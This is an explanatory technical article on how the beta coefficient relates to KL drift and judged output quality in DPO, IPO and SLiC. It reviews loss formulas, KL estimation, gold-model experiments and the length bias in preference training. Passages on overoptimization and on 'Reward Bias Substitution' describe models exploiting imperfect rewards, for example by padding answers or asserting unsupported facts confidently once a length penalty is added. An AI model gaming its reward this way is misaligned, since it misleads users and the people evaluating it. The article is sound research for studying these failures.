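# KL divergence and output quality at fixed beta in DPO, IPO and SLiC: what the experiments measured

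## What the experiments measure: beta, KL divergence and a gold judge

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Direct alignment algorithms are one way to do the second step. They train the model directly on the preference pairs, with a loss like that of an ordinary classifier, so they don't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Three early examples are DPO (direct preference optimization), IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

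DPO, IPO and SLiC all have a coefficient called beta (β), which practitioners choose before training and normally keep constant. Beta is meant to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, so a larger beta should mean less drift. In 2023 and 2024, several groups tested this on models that are small by 2026 standards. They trained at fixed values of beta, measured the drift as a KL divergence, and had a judge that was not used in training score the outputs.

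The model being trained is called the policy, π, and defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

### Reward minus beta times KL

Beta comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise

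E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so the policy should stay near such text. And without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

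This objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π_β, is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the proof in an appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They divide the objective by β and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β), which lets them combine the terms under one logarithm and rewrite the objective as log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_β). The policy does not affect log Z(x), and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_β.

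Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and the reward of the better one is a point higher. At β = 1 the optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1 and the KL divergence to 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two responses that are equally likely under the reference.

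For a real language model Z(x) is out of reach, because it sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this by algebra. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in each and cancels. What is left is beta times the margin,

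ρ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin ρ is the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses under the policy, minus the same difference under the reference. Any loss that fits a reward model through reward differences becomes a loss on the policy when βρ replaces the reward difference. Training then requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy.

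### Three losses at beta 0.1

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, generalized this recipe. Each method applies a function f to βρ and averages the result over the dataset, and the methods differ only in which classifier loss they use as f. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss and SLiC the hinge loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the three losses the same way.

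Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so ρ is zero for every pair. The table lists the slope of the loss with respect to ρ at β = 0.1, with its sign reversed. A positive number means that a training step tends to raise the margin ρ.

| Method | Loss | Push at ρ = 0 | Push at ρ = 10 | Push at ρ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
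| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss has a constant gradient until ρ reaches 1/β, which is 10 here, and a gradient of zero beyond that. The squared loss is also smallest at ρ = 10, but it pulls pairs that overshoot back toward that value. The logistic loss keeps increasing ρ at every value, because its gradient has fallen by nearly half between ρ = 0 and ρ = 10 and continues to shrink but never reaches zero.

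A margin of 10 means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold since the start of training. The change per token can still be small, because a text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that the model reads and writes). For two 100-token summaries, an average shift of 0.1 per token in the gap between them produces a margin of 10.

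Azar and colleagues designed IPO because DPO can lack a finite optimum. If one response beats another every time, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then gives the loser probability zero whatever the KL coefficient. They argue that this can easily happen when a dataset has only a handful of comparisons, because a response that people prefer 80% of the time may win all of them. In their view, RLHF partly avoids the problem because the reward model underfits in practice and its rewards stay far from infinite. IPO replaces the unbounded reward with the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and one response that always wins, the IPO optimum gives the winner a probability of 62% at a coefficient of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both.

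Their evidence consisted of toy problems with three or four possible actions. On a dataset of three consistent comparisons, DPO ended at the deterministic policy for every coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed nearer to the reference when the coefficient was large. Tang and colleagues reproduced the contrast and found that the hinge loss behaves like IPO's squared loss. They also argued that the contrast matters less in practice, because real preferences are almost never deterministic and DPO's logistic loss behaves reasonably well when preferences disagree. This argument is only partly convincing for language models, because a pair that occurs once in a dataset has one label, which makes the preference for that pair look certain. If anything limits the growth of ρ, it has to be disagreement between similar pairs or the end of training.

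This form of SLiC is a simplified variant of the original. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge to the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without dividing by the reference model's probabilities. A pair therefore contributed no gradient if the starting model already favoured the preferred response by a wide enough gap, whereas in the version with ρ every pair starts at ρ = 0 and contributes a gradient. *SLiC-HF* also added a supervised term, a cross-entropy loss on target texts, to keep the policy near its starting point. Tang and colleagues drop this term, so "SLiC" in the later comparisons means only the hinge loss on βρ.

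### Two papers, one beta, different settings

The notation is less consistent than the formulas suggest. Azar and colleagues call the coefficient τ, and their squared loss is smallest when the margin ρ is 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the target margin is therefore 5, half the value in the table. The factor of two arises because each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in the order winner-loser with target 1/τ and once in reverse with target 0. No single margin can meet both targets, so the loss is smallest halfway between them.

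Later authors kept the halved target but renamed the coefficient to β. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) has (ρ − 1/(2β))², and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) has (βρ − 1/2)². In both, β = 0.1 gives a target of 5, the same margin as β = 0.2 in the IPO notation of Tang and colleagues. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reverses the direction by treating β as an inverse temperature and putting 1/β in front of the KL term, so a larger β weakens the KL penalty.

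The SLiC-HF paper also uses the letter β, but for the width of the hinge, also written δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1.0. Since max(0, 1 − βρ) equals β · max(0, 1/β − ρ), this width corresponds to 1/β in the usual notation. Raising it therefore permits a larger gap, the opposite of the effect of raising the usual β.

Even with the notation settled, the same beta does not restrain the policy equally under the three losses. Tang and colleagues compare the smooth losses by expanding each around ρ = 0. By their formula, DPO at a given β behaves near that point like IPO at β/2, so DPO needs a higher β for the same restraint. SLiC's hinge loss has a corner, so the expansion does not cover it. When DPO and IPO are compared at the same beta, we would therefore expect IPO to have a lower KL.

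### Measuring the drift

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

To estimate the KL divergence, researchers sample responses from the policy for many prompts. They divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average the results. An exact value would require a sum over all possible texts, so every KL figure in these experiments is an estimate.

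*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) examines how good such estimates are. The plain average is unbiased, or correct on average over repeated draws, but it is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. For example, if a policy gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reference gives each 50%, the true value is 0.020 nats. A single draw gives either 0.18 or −0.22, so many draws are needed to bring the average reliably close to the true value.

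A common remedy, due to John Schulman, adds the term π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each draw. The term has an expected value of zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and it makes every draw non-negative. In the toy case the draws become 0.016 and 0.027. The added term doesn't always reduce noise, though, and in 2025 Amini and colleagues found cases where the variance was unbounded. Their own estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the token the policy sampled. They proved that its variance is never higher than that of the plain average, and it gave much steadier values for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. A small difference in KL between two runs in the earlier papers may therefore be sampling noise, especially when the KL is near zero.

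Direct alignment methods train on responses already in the dataset, so the log-ratios for those responses are available at every step without extra computation. However, averaging them does not give the KL divergence. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which implements Schulman's estimator, the result no longer estimates either KL divergence when the tokens come from any source other than the scored policy. To measure the drift properly, researchers have to stop at a checkpoint, generate fresh responses from the policy and score them under both the policy and the reference model.

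KL divergence has two directions. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is large when the policy produces responses that the reference would hardly ever produce. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the reference would produce. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy puts all of its probability on one, the first quantity is 0.69 nats and the second is infinite. RLHF penalises the first, which is what "measured KL" means below. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also plot an approximation of the second, which they call the forward KL, using the log-ratios of preferred responses in held-out data.

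The units of KL divergence cause as much confusion as its direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL divergence of a response is also a sum over positions. A policy that drifts by 0.5 nats per token over 100 tokens has drifted by 50 nats per response, so one paper may report 0.5 and another 50 for the same model.

Per-response KL also grows with answer length, even if the drift at each token stays the same, and preference training tends to lengthen answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, summaries grew from about 24 words after supervised fine-tuning to about 38 after SLiC. At constant drift per token, that change alone would raise the per-response KL by some 60%.

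### A large model in the role of the true judge

The experiments measure quality as well as drift, but quality is hard to measure because it requires a judge that training has not already exploited. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter SLiC model to the human-written references 86% of the time, up from 45% before preference training. The same ranking model had picked the winners and losers in the training pairs, so its high score shows only that the SLiC model learned to produce summaries it prefers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare four summaries of each document, and the raters chose the SLiC summary as best in 73% of cases.

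Human raters can serve as an independent judge, but they are expensive, and tracing a whole curve of quality against drift takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a cheaper substitute, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

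The true score is always known in this setup, so the damage from optimising an imperfect proxy can be measured. The gold score first rose with the KL divergence from the starting policy and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The curves were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to fit a formula for the gold score as a function of the square root of the KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later applied this formula to DPO, IPO and SLiC.

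Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its coefficient, a stronger penalty made the run settle earlier and at a smaller KL distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their hyperparameters. If it carries over to direct alignment, beta determines where a run ends up on the curve of quality against KL distance but does not change the curve.

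They also measured best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the initial policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for a comparable effect. KL values are therefore not comparable between optimisation methods, and the KL value of a peak under reinforcement learning is little help in locating the peak under DPO.

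A direct alignment algorithm has no separate proxy whose score could diverge from the gold score, so the experiments keep only the gold judge, in various forms. Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters as their judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which of two summaries was better. Both groups report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed comparison response. Overoptimization then means that the win rate falls as training moves the policy further from the reference.

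A falling win rate means something partly different when GPT-4 is the judge. In the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the gold model both labelled the data and scored the results, so optimising harder would not have lowered a perfect learner's score. GPT-4's judgments may differ from those of the human raters who labelled the Reddit summaries, so some of the fall could come from a policy that has learned the raters' preferences well. A fall after an initial rise is harder to explain this way, because the raters' and GPT-4's judgments would have to agree at first and diverge later, but it is still possible. For example, raters may keep favouring longer summaries after GPT-4 has started scoring them lower for their length.

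### What a smaller beta should do

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe beta as the parameter that controls the deviation from the reference policy. For the RLHF objective with a fixed reward, one can prove the direction of this effect by comparing the optimal policies at a small and a large beta. Each policy scores at least as well as the other on the objective with its own beta. Adding these two inequalities cancels the rewards and shows that the KL divergence is at least as large at the small beta as at the large one.

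The losses on preference pairs also favour larger margins at smaller β. Suppose that labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time. A perfect DPO fit makes βρ equal to 1 for that pair at any β, so the margin ρ is 1 at β = 1, 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. The targets of IPO and SLiC also scale with 1/β. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the policy that globally minimises one of these losses is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for a reward function that minimises the corresponding reward loss.

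A smaller beta should therefore give more drift, so among runs that differ only in beta, the measured KL should rise as beta falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues assume this when they call their seven settings of beta "KL budgets", although the loss neither caps nor computes the KL. The proofs apply to finished optimisation, but a real run stops after a set number of steps. Its loss is also computed only on responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence is measured on responses the policy itself writes. Finally, beta scales the gradient, so a small value can slow the drift it is meant to permit.

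## Early sweeps of beta: film-review sentiment and length-penalised DPO

The paper that introduced DPO includes an early test of how reward and drift change together at several values of beta. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, a task they chose because an existing sentiment classifier could serve as the true reward. The classifier labelled the training pairs and later scored the trained policies, as the gold model did in the work of Gao and colleagues.

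### Reward against KL on film reviews

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews from the film site IMDb, then had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens. The four continuations made six pairs per opening, or 150,000 pairs in total. The preferred continuation in each pair was the one the classifier rated as more likely to be positive.

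They trained DPO once at each of four values of β: 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They compared it mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, using target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Some PPO runs used a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, and others used the classifier's score directly. Including two simpler baselines, there were 22 runs. Every 100 training steps until convergence, they generated responses to test prompts and recorded the average reward and the measured KL per response.

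DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, above even the PPO runs that received the true reward. At any given KL, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the true reward, achieves the highest possible reward. A perfect optimiser with access to r would find that policy and DPO could at best match it, so PPO must have fallen well short of the optimum.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues mention no decline in reward at high KL, but the task made a decline unlikely. Sentiment is easy to learn from 150,000 pairs, and the labels contained no noise because the same classifier labelled every pair. The classifier also measures only sentiment, so a policy that had drifted far enough to write the same gushing sentence in every review would probably still have scored high.

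Because the labels are noiseless, DPO may have no finite optimum at any beta, a problem that Azar and colleagues raised. The final KL would then depend partly on when training stops.

### Four betas on one frontier

A reward-KL frontier shows the best reward that any checkpoint of any run achieved at each level of KL. This is a fair way to compare DPO with PPO, but it can hide a decline within a single run. Suppose a run at β = 0.05 passes through KL values of 3, 8 and 15 with rewards of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.85, and a run at β = 0.1 reaches a reward of 0.95 at a KL of 15. The pooled frontier is then 0.80, 0.95, 0.95, which never falls even though the first run lost about a tenth of its reward after its peak.

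Pooling also hides when in training each checkpoint was taken. A checkpoint with a KL of 8 may come from the start of a run with a small beta or from the end of a run with a large one. If Gao and colleagues' finding carries over, both have the same reward and pooling does no harm, but checking this requires separating the points by beta. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also don't list the final KL of each run, so the experiment doesn't show how well beta predicted the drift.

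Their other experiments used a single beta per task, 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 for dialogue, with almost no tuning. For dialogue, they also tracked the win rate during training. It peaked quickly and then fell slightly, and they asked in their discussion whether this was overoptimization.

### A price per token in the DPO loss

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation for the early peak. They argued that DPO first trains the model to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to prefer as a judge, and that little else improves afterwards. To test this, they needed a version of DPO that doesn't gain from length.

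They subtracted a price α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The algebra that leads from that objective to DPO still works, and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−[βρ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)])),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Take a pair in which people prefer one response 73% of the time, so that the term in square brackets should equal 1. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO needs a margin ρ of 10. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer, the length term supplies 0.2 and a margin of 8 is enough. If the preferred response is 20 tokens shorter, the margin has to reach 12. The policy thus learns less from pairs that the longer response won and more from pairs that the shorter one won.

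Park and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on two datasets of human preferences, Anthropic-HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They trained on each dataset with β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with and without the length penalty. They then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the preferred response in the dataset.

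For HH, the penalty weights (α) were 0.005 and 0.01. For TL;DR, the paper gives 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller pair is more plausible, since at α = 0.5 a ten-token difference in length would add 5 to the bracket and far outweigh the other terms for that pair of responses.

Some later developers have changed how DPO counts length instead of adding a penalty. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes DPO with the mean log-ratio per token instead of the sum, because a summed margin grows with the number of tokens. Dividing by length makes its β = 5 equivalent to β = 0.05 in the usual loss for two responses of 100 tokens, and to β = 0.005 for two of 1,000 tokens. The setting is therefore much less strict than it looks next to the early sweeps, where every β except the top one for film reviews was far lower than 5.

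### Equal length, unequal drift

The preferred responses in both datasets are only 5 to 8% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens on HH and 37.9 against 35.2 on TL;DR. Yet models trained with ordinary DPO gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers grew longer as beta fell, as expected if a smaller beta permits more drift. With the length penalty, answers stayed close in length to those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

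Length growth isn't confined to small models from 2024. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes the training of a company's in-house model, DPO improved benchmark scores but raised the mean answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers came to prefer a reinforcement learning method with a length penalty and a larger KL coefficient, which reduced the mean to 1,220 tokens.

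The most informative comparison in Park and colleagues' sweep is between runs with the same average answer length. Penalised runs with a small beta matched the length of the runs at β = 0.5, but their win rates were about 20% higher on HH and about 15% higher on TL;DR, and their measured KL was also higher. The paper gives the small betas as 0.05 and 0.01, but 0.01 doesn't appear in the sweep, so the second value is probably 0.1.

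Park and colleagues report that the gains in win rate and the increases in KL were statistically significant. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 90% confidence interval of about plus or minus five percentage points. At a fixed beta, however, the penalty hardly changed the win rate, which rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Neither change was significant.

Matching the lengths removes most of the advantage that longer answers would get from a judge biased towards them. The low-beta runs must therefore have learned something else that GPT-4 preferred. Park and colleagues don't say whether they measured KL per response or per token, but at equal length both measures rank the runs in the same order. So a smaller beta produced more drift per token as well as longer answers. Across all their runs, they found only a weak correlation between KL and length, and they concluded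 that length accounts for only part of the KL.

The prompt that Park and colleagues gave the judge makes comparisons between runs of different lengths less reliable, especially on TL;DR. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had tried two prompts for comparing summaries, one that asked only which summary covered the important points better and one that also asked for concision. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did. When they compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, people chose DPO 58% of the time, GPT-4 with the concise prompt 54% and GPT-4 with the simple prompt 47%. Park and colleagues used the simple prompt, so the small drop in win rate with the length penalty on TL;DR may come from the judge's bias towards longer summaries.

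### Two epochs on dialogue

Park and colleagues also tracked an ordinary DPO run and a length-penalised run on HH for two epochs (two passes over the training data) at β = 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO had reached its highest win rate, and its answers were almost twice as long as those of the supervised fine-tuned model. After that, its length and KL kept rising but its win rate did not. In the penalised run, length barely grew, KL rose slowly, and the win rate improved throughout. The penalised run ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and not much more than half the length.

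If these KL values are per response, they allow a rough estimate of how much verbosity contributed to the drift. At the same drift per token, halving the length would halve the KL, which would account for most of the reduction. The remaining drop, from about 50% to below 40%, would come from less drift per token. The estimate assumes that drift is spread evenly over an answer, which Park and colleagues didn't test. It also applies to an unusually strong penalty, α = 0.1, which is ten times the largest weight in their HH sweep.

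The steady improvement is weaker evidence about overoptimization. The penalised run never drifted as far as the ordinary one, so it may have stopped before the KL at which its win rate would have started to fall. The run does support the claim that length caused the early peak, but it doesn't show whether DPO learned little besides length or also learned other things that GPT-4 failed to reward once the answers were long.

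DPO doesn't always double the length of answers, either. In a smaller test, Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by GPT. Ordinary DPO lengthened its answers by less than 10%, from 252 to 276 tokens, and raised its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 5.92 to 6.48. The length-penalised version scored 6.50 with 269 tokens. The penalty therefore didn't reduce the improvement, but ordinary DPO had added little length for it to remove.

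### Length in the implicit reward

To find out where the extra length comes from, Park and colleagues looked at the implicit reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the reward that a DPO policy has learned. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on responses the policy generated. They concluded that DPO learns a reward that is nearly unrelated to length on familiar text but rises with length when it extrapolates to the longer text the policy generates.

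The measured KL per response is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so these percentages mean that length explains a third to a half of the variation in how much each response contributes to the KL estimate. This doesn't mean that length causes the same share of the KL itself.

Part of the correlation also comes from arithmetic. On text sampled from the policy, the expected log-ratio of each token is zero or positive, so longer responses tend to have a higher total even if the policy has no preference for length. This doesn't hold for responses from the dataset, because the policy didn't write them. Any policy that has drifted would therefore show some contrast between the two kinds of text, so the 30 to 46% probably overstates the learned preference for length.

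Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the regression for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at many checkpoints. Length explained much more of the log-ratio in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every model size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. The arithmetic effect should grow with drift per token, so it can't easily account for this second pattern. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates winners from losers, which in human preference data is often length.

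### Overoptimization with the penalty in place

If verbosity caused the decline in quality at high KL, a length penalty should remove it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries by training Pythia 2.8B with and without Park and colleagues' length penalty and plotting GPT-4 win rates against KL. This was a side experiment to their main sweep of seven betas with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

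The penalty changed the shape of the frontier, but the win rate still rose and then fell. At low KL the penalised model had a lower win rate than the standard one, although its length-corrected win rate was higher. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write that the penalty doesn't alleviate overoptimization and "might even exacerbate it". The weaker result at low KL fits the regression. If a model near the reference improves its win rate largely by writing more, a length penalty removes its easiest way to improve. The result is weaker evidence about true quality, because GPT-4 may have overvalued the extra length.

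The regression also suggests that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the later decline, because length explained most at small KL budgets and win rates fell at large ones. Length can therefore account for much of the early drift and of the quick rise in win rate on HH, but for little of the fall at high KL on TL;DR. The evidence for this is thin, since the penalised runs cover one model size and one dataset, and no one measured drift per token in them.

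Penalising one feature may push the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this in a reinforcement learning experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

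They didn't run the experiment with DPO, but one of Park and colleagues' sample answers fits the same pattern. When asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck, the ordinary DPO model rambled about driver's manuals and trips with couches. The length-penalised model replied briefly and confidently that renters need at least 2.5 years of driving experience, which nothing in the conversation supported. GPT-4 preferred that reply to the one in the dataset.

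## Six preference losses scored by an 11-billion-parameter gold model

The sweeps described so far covered only DPO, at three or four values of beta. In the February 2024 paper that put DPO, IPO and SLiC into one formula, Tang and colleagues trained models on summaries with six losses, at betas from about 0.01 to 100. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. They also examined how these losses can limit KL when none of them contains a KL term.

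### A push and a brake in the loss

At the start of training ρ is zero for every pair. While it stays small, a smooth loss f(βρ) is close to the first three terms of its Taylor series:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[ρ²],

where the averages run over the pairs in the dataset. The first term is a constant. The slope f′(0) is negative for all six losses, so training lowers the second term by raising ρ. The third term grows as ρ moves away from zero in either direction, so it acts as a penalty on leaving the reference policy.

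For IPO the expansion is exact, because (βρ − 1)² equals 1 − 2βρ + β²ρ². With respect to ρ, the preference term has slope −2β and the penalty has slope 2β²ρ, so the penalty cancels a fraction βρ of the preference term's slope. At a margin ρ of 5, that fraction is half at β = 0.1 but only 5% at β = 0.01. With a small beta, the penalty has almost no effect until the policy's margins are very large.

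For DPO the expansion gives log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8. This expression is smallest at ρ = 2/β, or 20 at β = 0.1, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as ρ increases. The expansion is therefore useful for understanding early DPO training but of little use for predicting where training ends.

Tang and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC with three losses from research on classifiers. In the table, the brake is the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which measures the strength of the penalty relative to the push. The last column describes the push on pairs with βρ above 1.

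| Loss | f(βρ) | Brake near ρ = 0 | Push beyond βρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (βρ − 1)² | 1 | reversed |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − βρ)² | 1 | none |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 0 | none |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.5 | weaker, never zero |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | 1 | weaker, never zero |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² | 0.5 | weaker, never zero |

The hinge loss has no squared term near ρ = 0, so only its corner at ρ = 1/β restrains the policy. The exponential loss is a useful test of the theory because it resembles a different loss in each of the two columns. Near the reference, it should restrain the policy as strongly as IPO does, but further out it behaves like DPO.

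### Dataset text and the policy's own text

The squared penalty averages over responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over responses that the policy writes. To see how much this matters, Tang and colleagues compared the gradients of the two. The gradient of the KL divergence is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The gradient of ½ρ² is ρ∇ρ, a product of two differences between the responses in a pair. Multiplying it out gives two terms that involve one response each and two cross terms that mix them. If both responses are drawn independently from the current policy, the cross terms average to zero, because the policy's probabilities sum to one and ∇log π therefore averages to zero over its own samples. The other two terms average to the KL gradient, up to a constant factor.

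So the squared penalty would act as a KL penalty if the pairs were sampled from the policy as it trains. In direct alignment they come from a fixed dataset, and the equality fails once the policy has moved. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) derived the penalty's gradient for a dataset sampled from the reference policy. This gradient contains an extra term that lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The size of this term is proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it grows as the policy drifts from the reference.

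A low penalty doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence, because the penalty depends only on the difference between the compared responses' log-ratios. Suppose the reference gives three responses A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the dataset compares only A with B. If training moves the policy to 5%, 5% and 90%, A and B each become nine times less likely. Their log-ratios change equally, so ρ and the penalty are still zero, but the KL divergence is 1.76 nats.

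*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows more generally, through counterexamples, that the KL divergence of a policy trained with DPO or IPO can be unbounded if the reference policy covers the possible responses poorly. This is because both methods regularise the policy only on text like the dataset's.

This is no reason to replace the squared penalty with another on the same data. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), when the samples come from another policy, the squared log-ratio is the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, training may never reach that optimum, or the dataset may not cover enough responses to define it.

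Tang and colleagues illustrated the first problem with a toy distribution on a line. The reference was a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy was the same mixture shifted by a distance c. The data came from three narrower bell curves centred elsewhere. At c = 0 the policy equals the reference, so both the KL and the penalty are zero. But the penalty also had low points far from c = 0, where gradient descent could stop while the KL was still large. The researchers needed at most five random attempts to produce this example, so such cases aren't hard to find.

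The two quantities moved together close to c = 0, which is encouraging because real training starts at the reference. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far this agreement extends in a problem with four possible actions. They fitted a policy to the optimal one for betas between 0.05 and 1 and calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of the KL and the penalty. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and a negative value means a small step to reduce the penalty would increase the KL. The similarity was high at large betas, fell quickly as beta shrank, and in places turned negative.

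### Tracking the penalty and KL during training

To test whether language models behave like the toy problems, Tang and colleagues trained a T5X model, one of Google's encoder-decoder language models, on the public Reddit summaries with human preference labels. They held beta constant in each run. They estimated the penalty and the KL every 200 steps up to step 2,000, because the penalty changed most at the start, and then every 2,000 steps until step 20,000.

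With the squared loss and a large beta, the penalty stayed low and the KL followed it fairly closely. With a small beta, the penalty grew quickly and its relation to the KL became hard to see, because the policy was far from the reference, where the theory no longer guarantees that the two agree.

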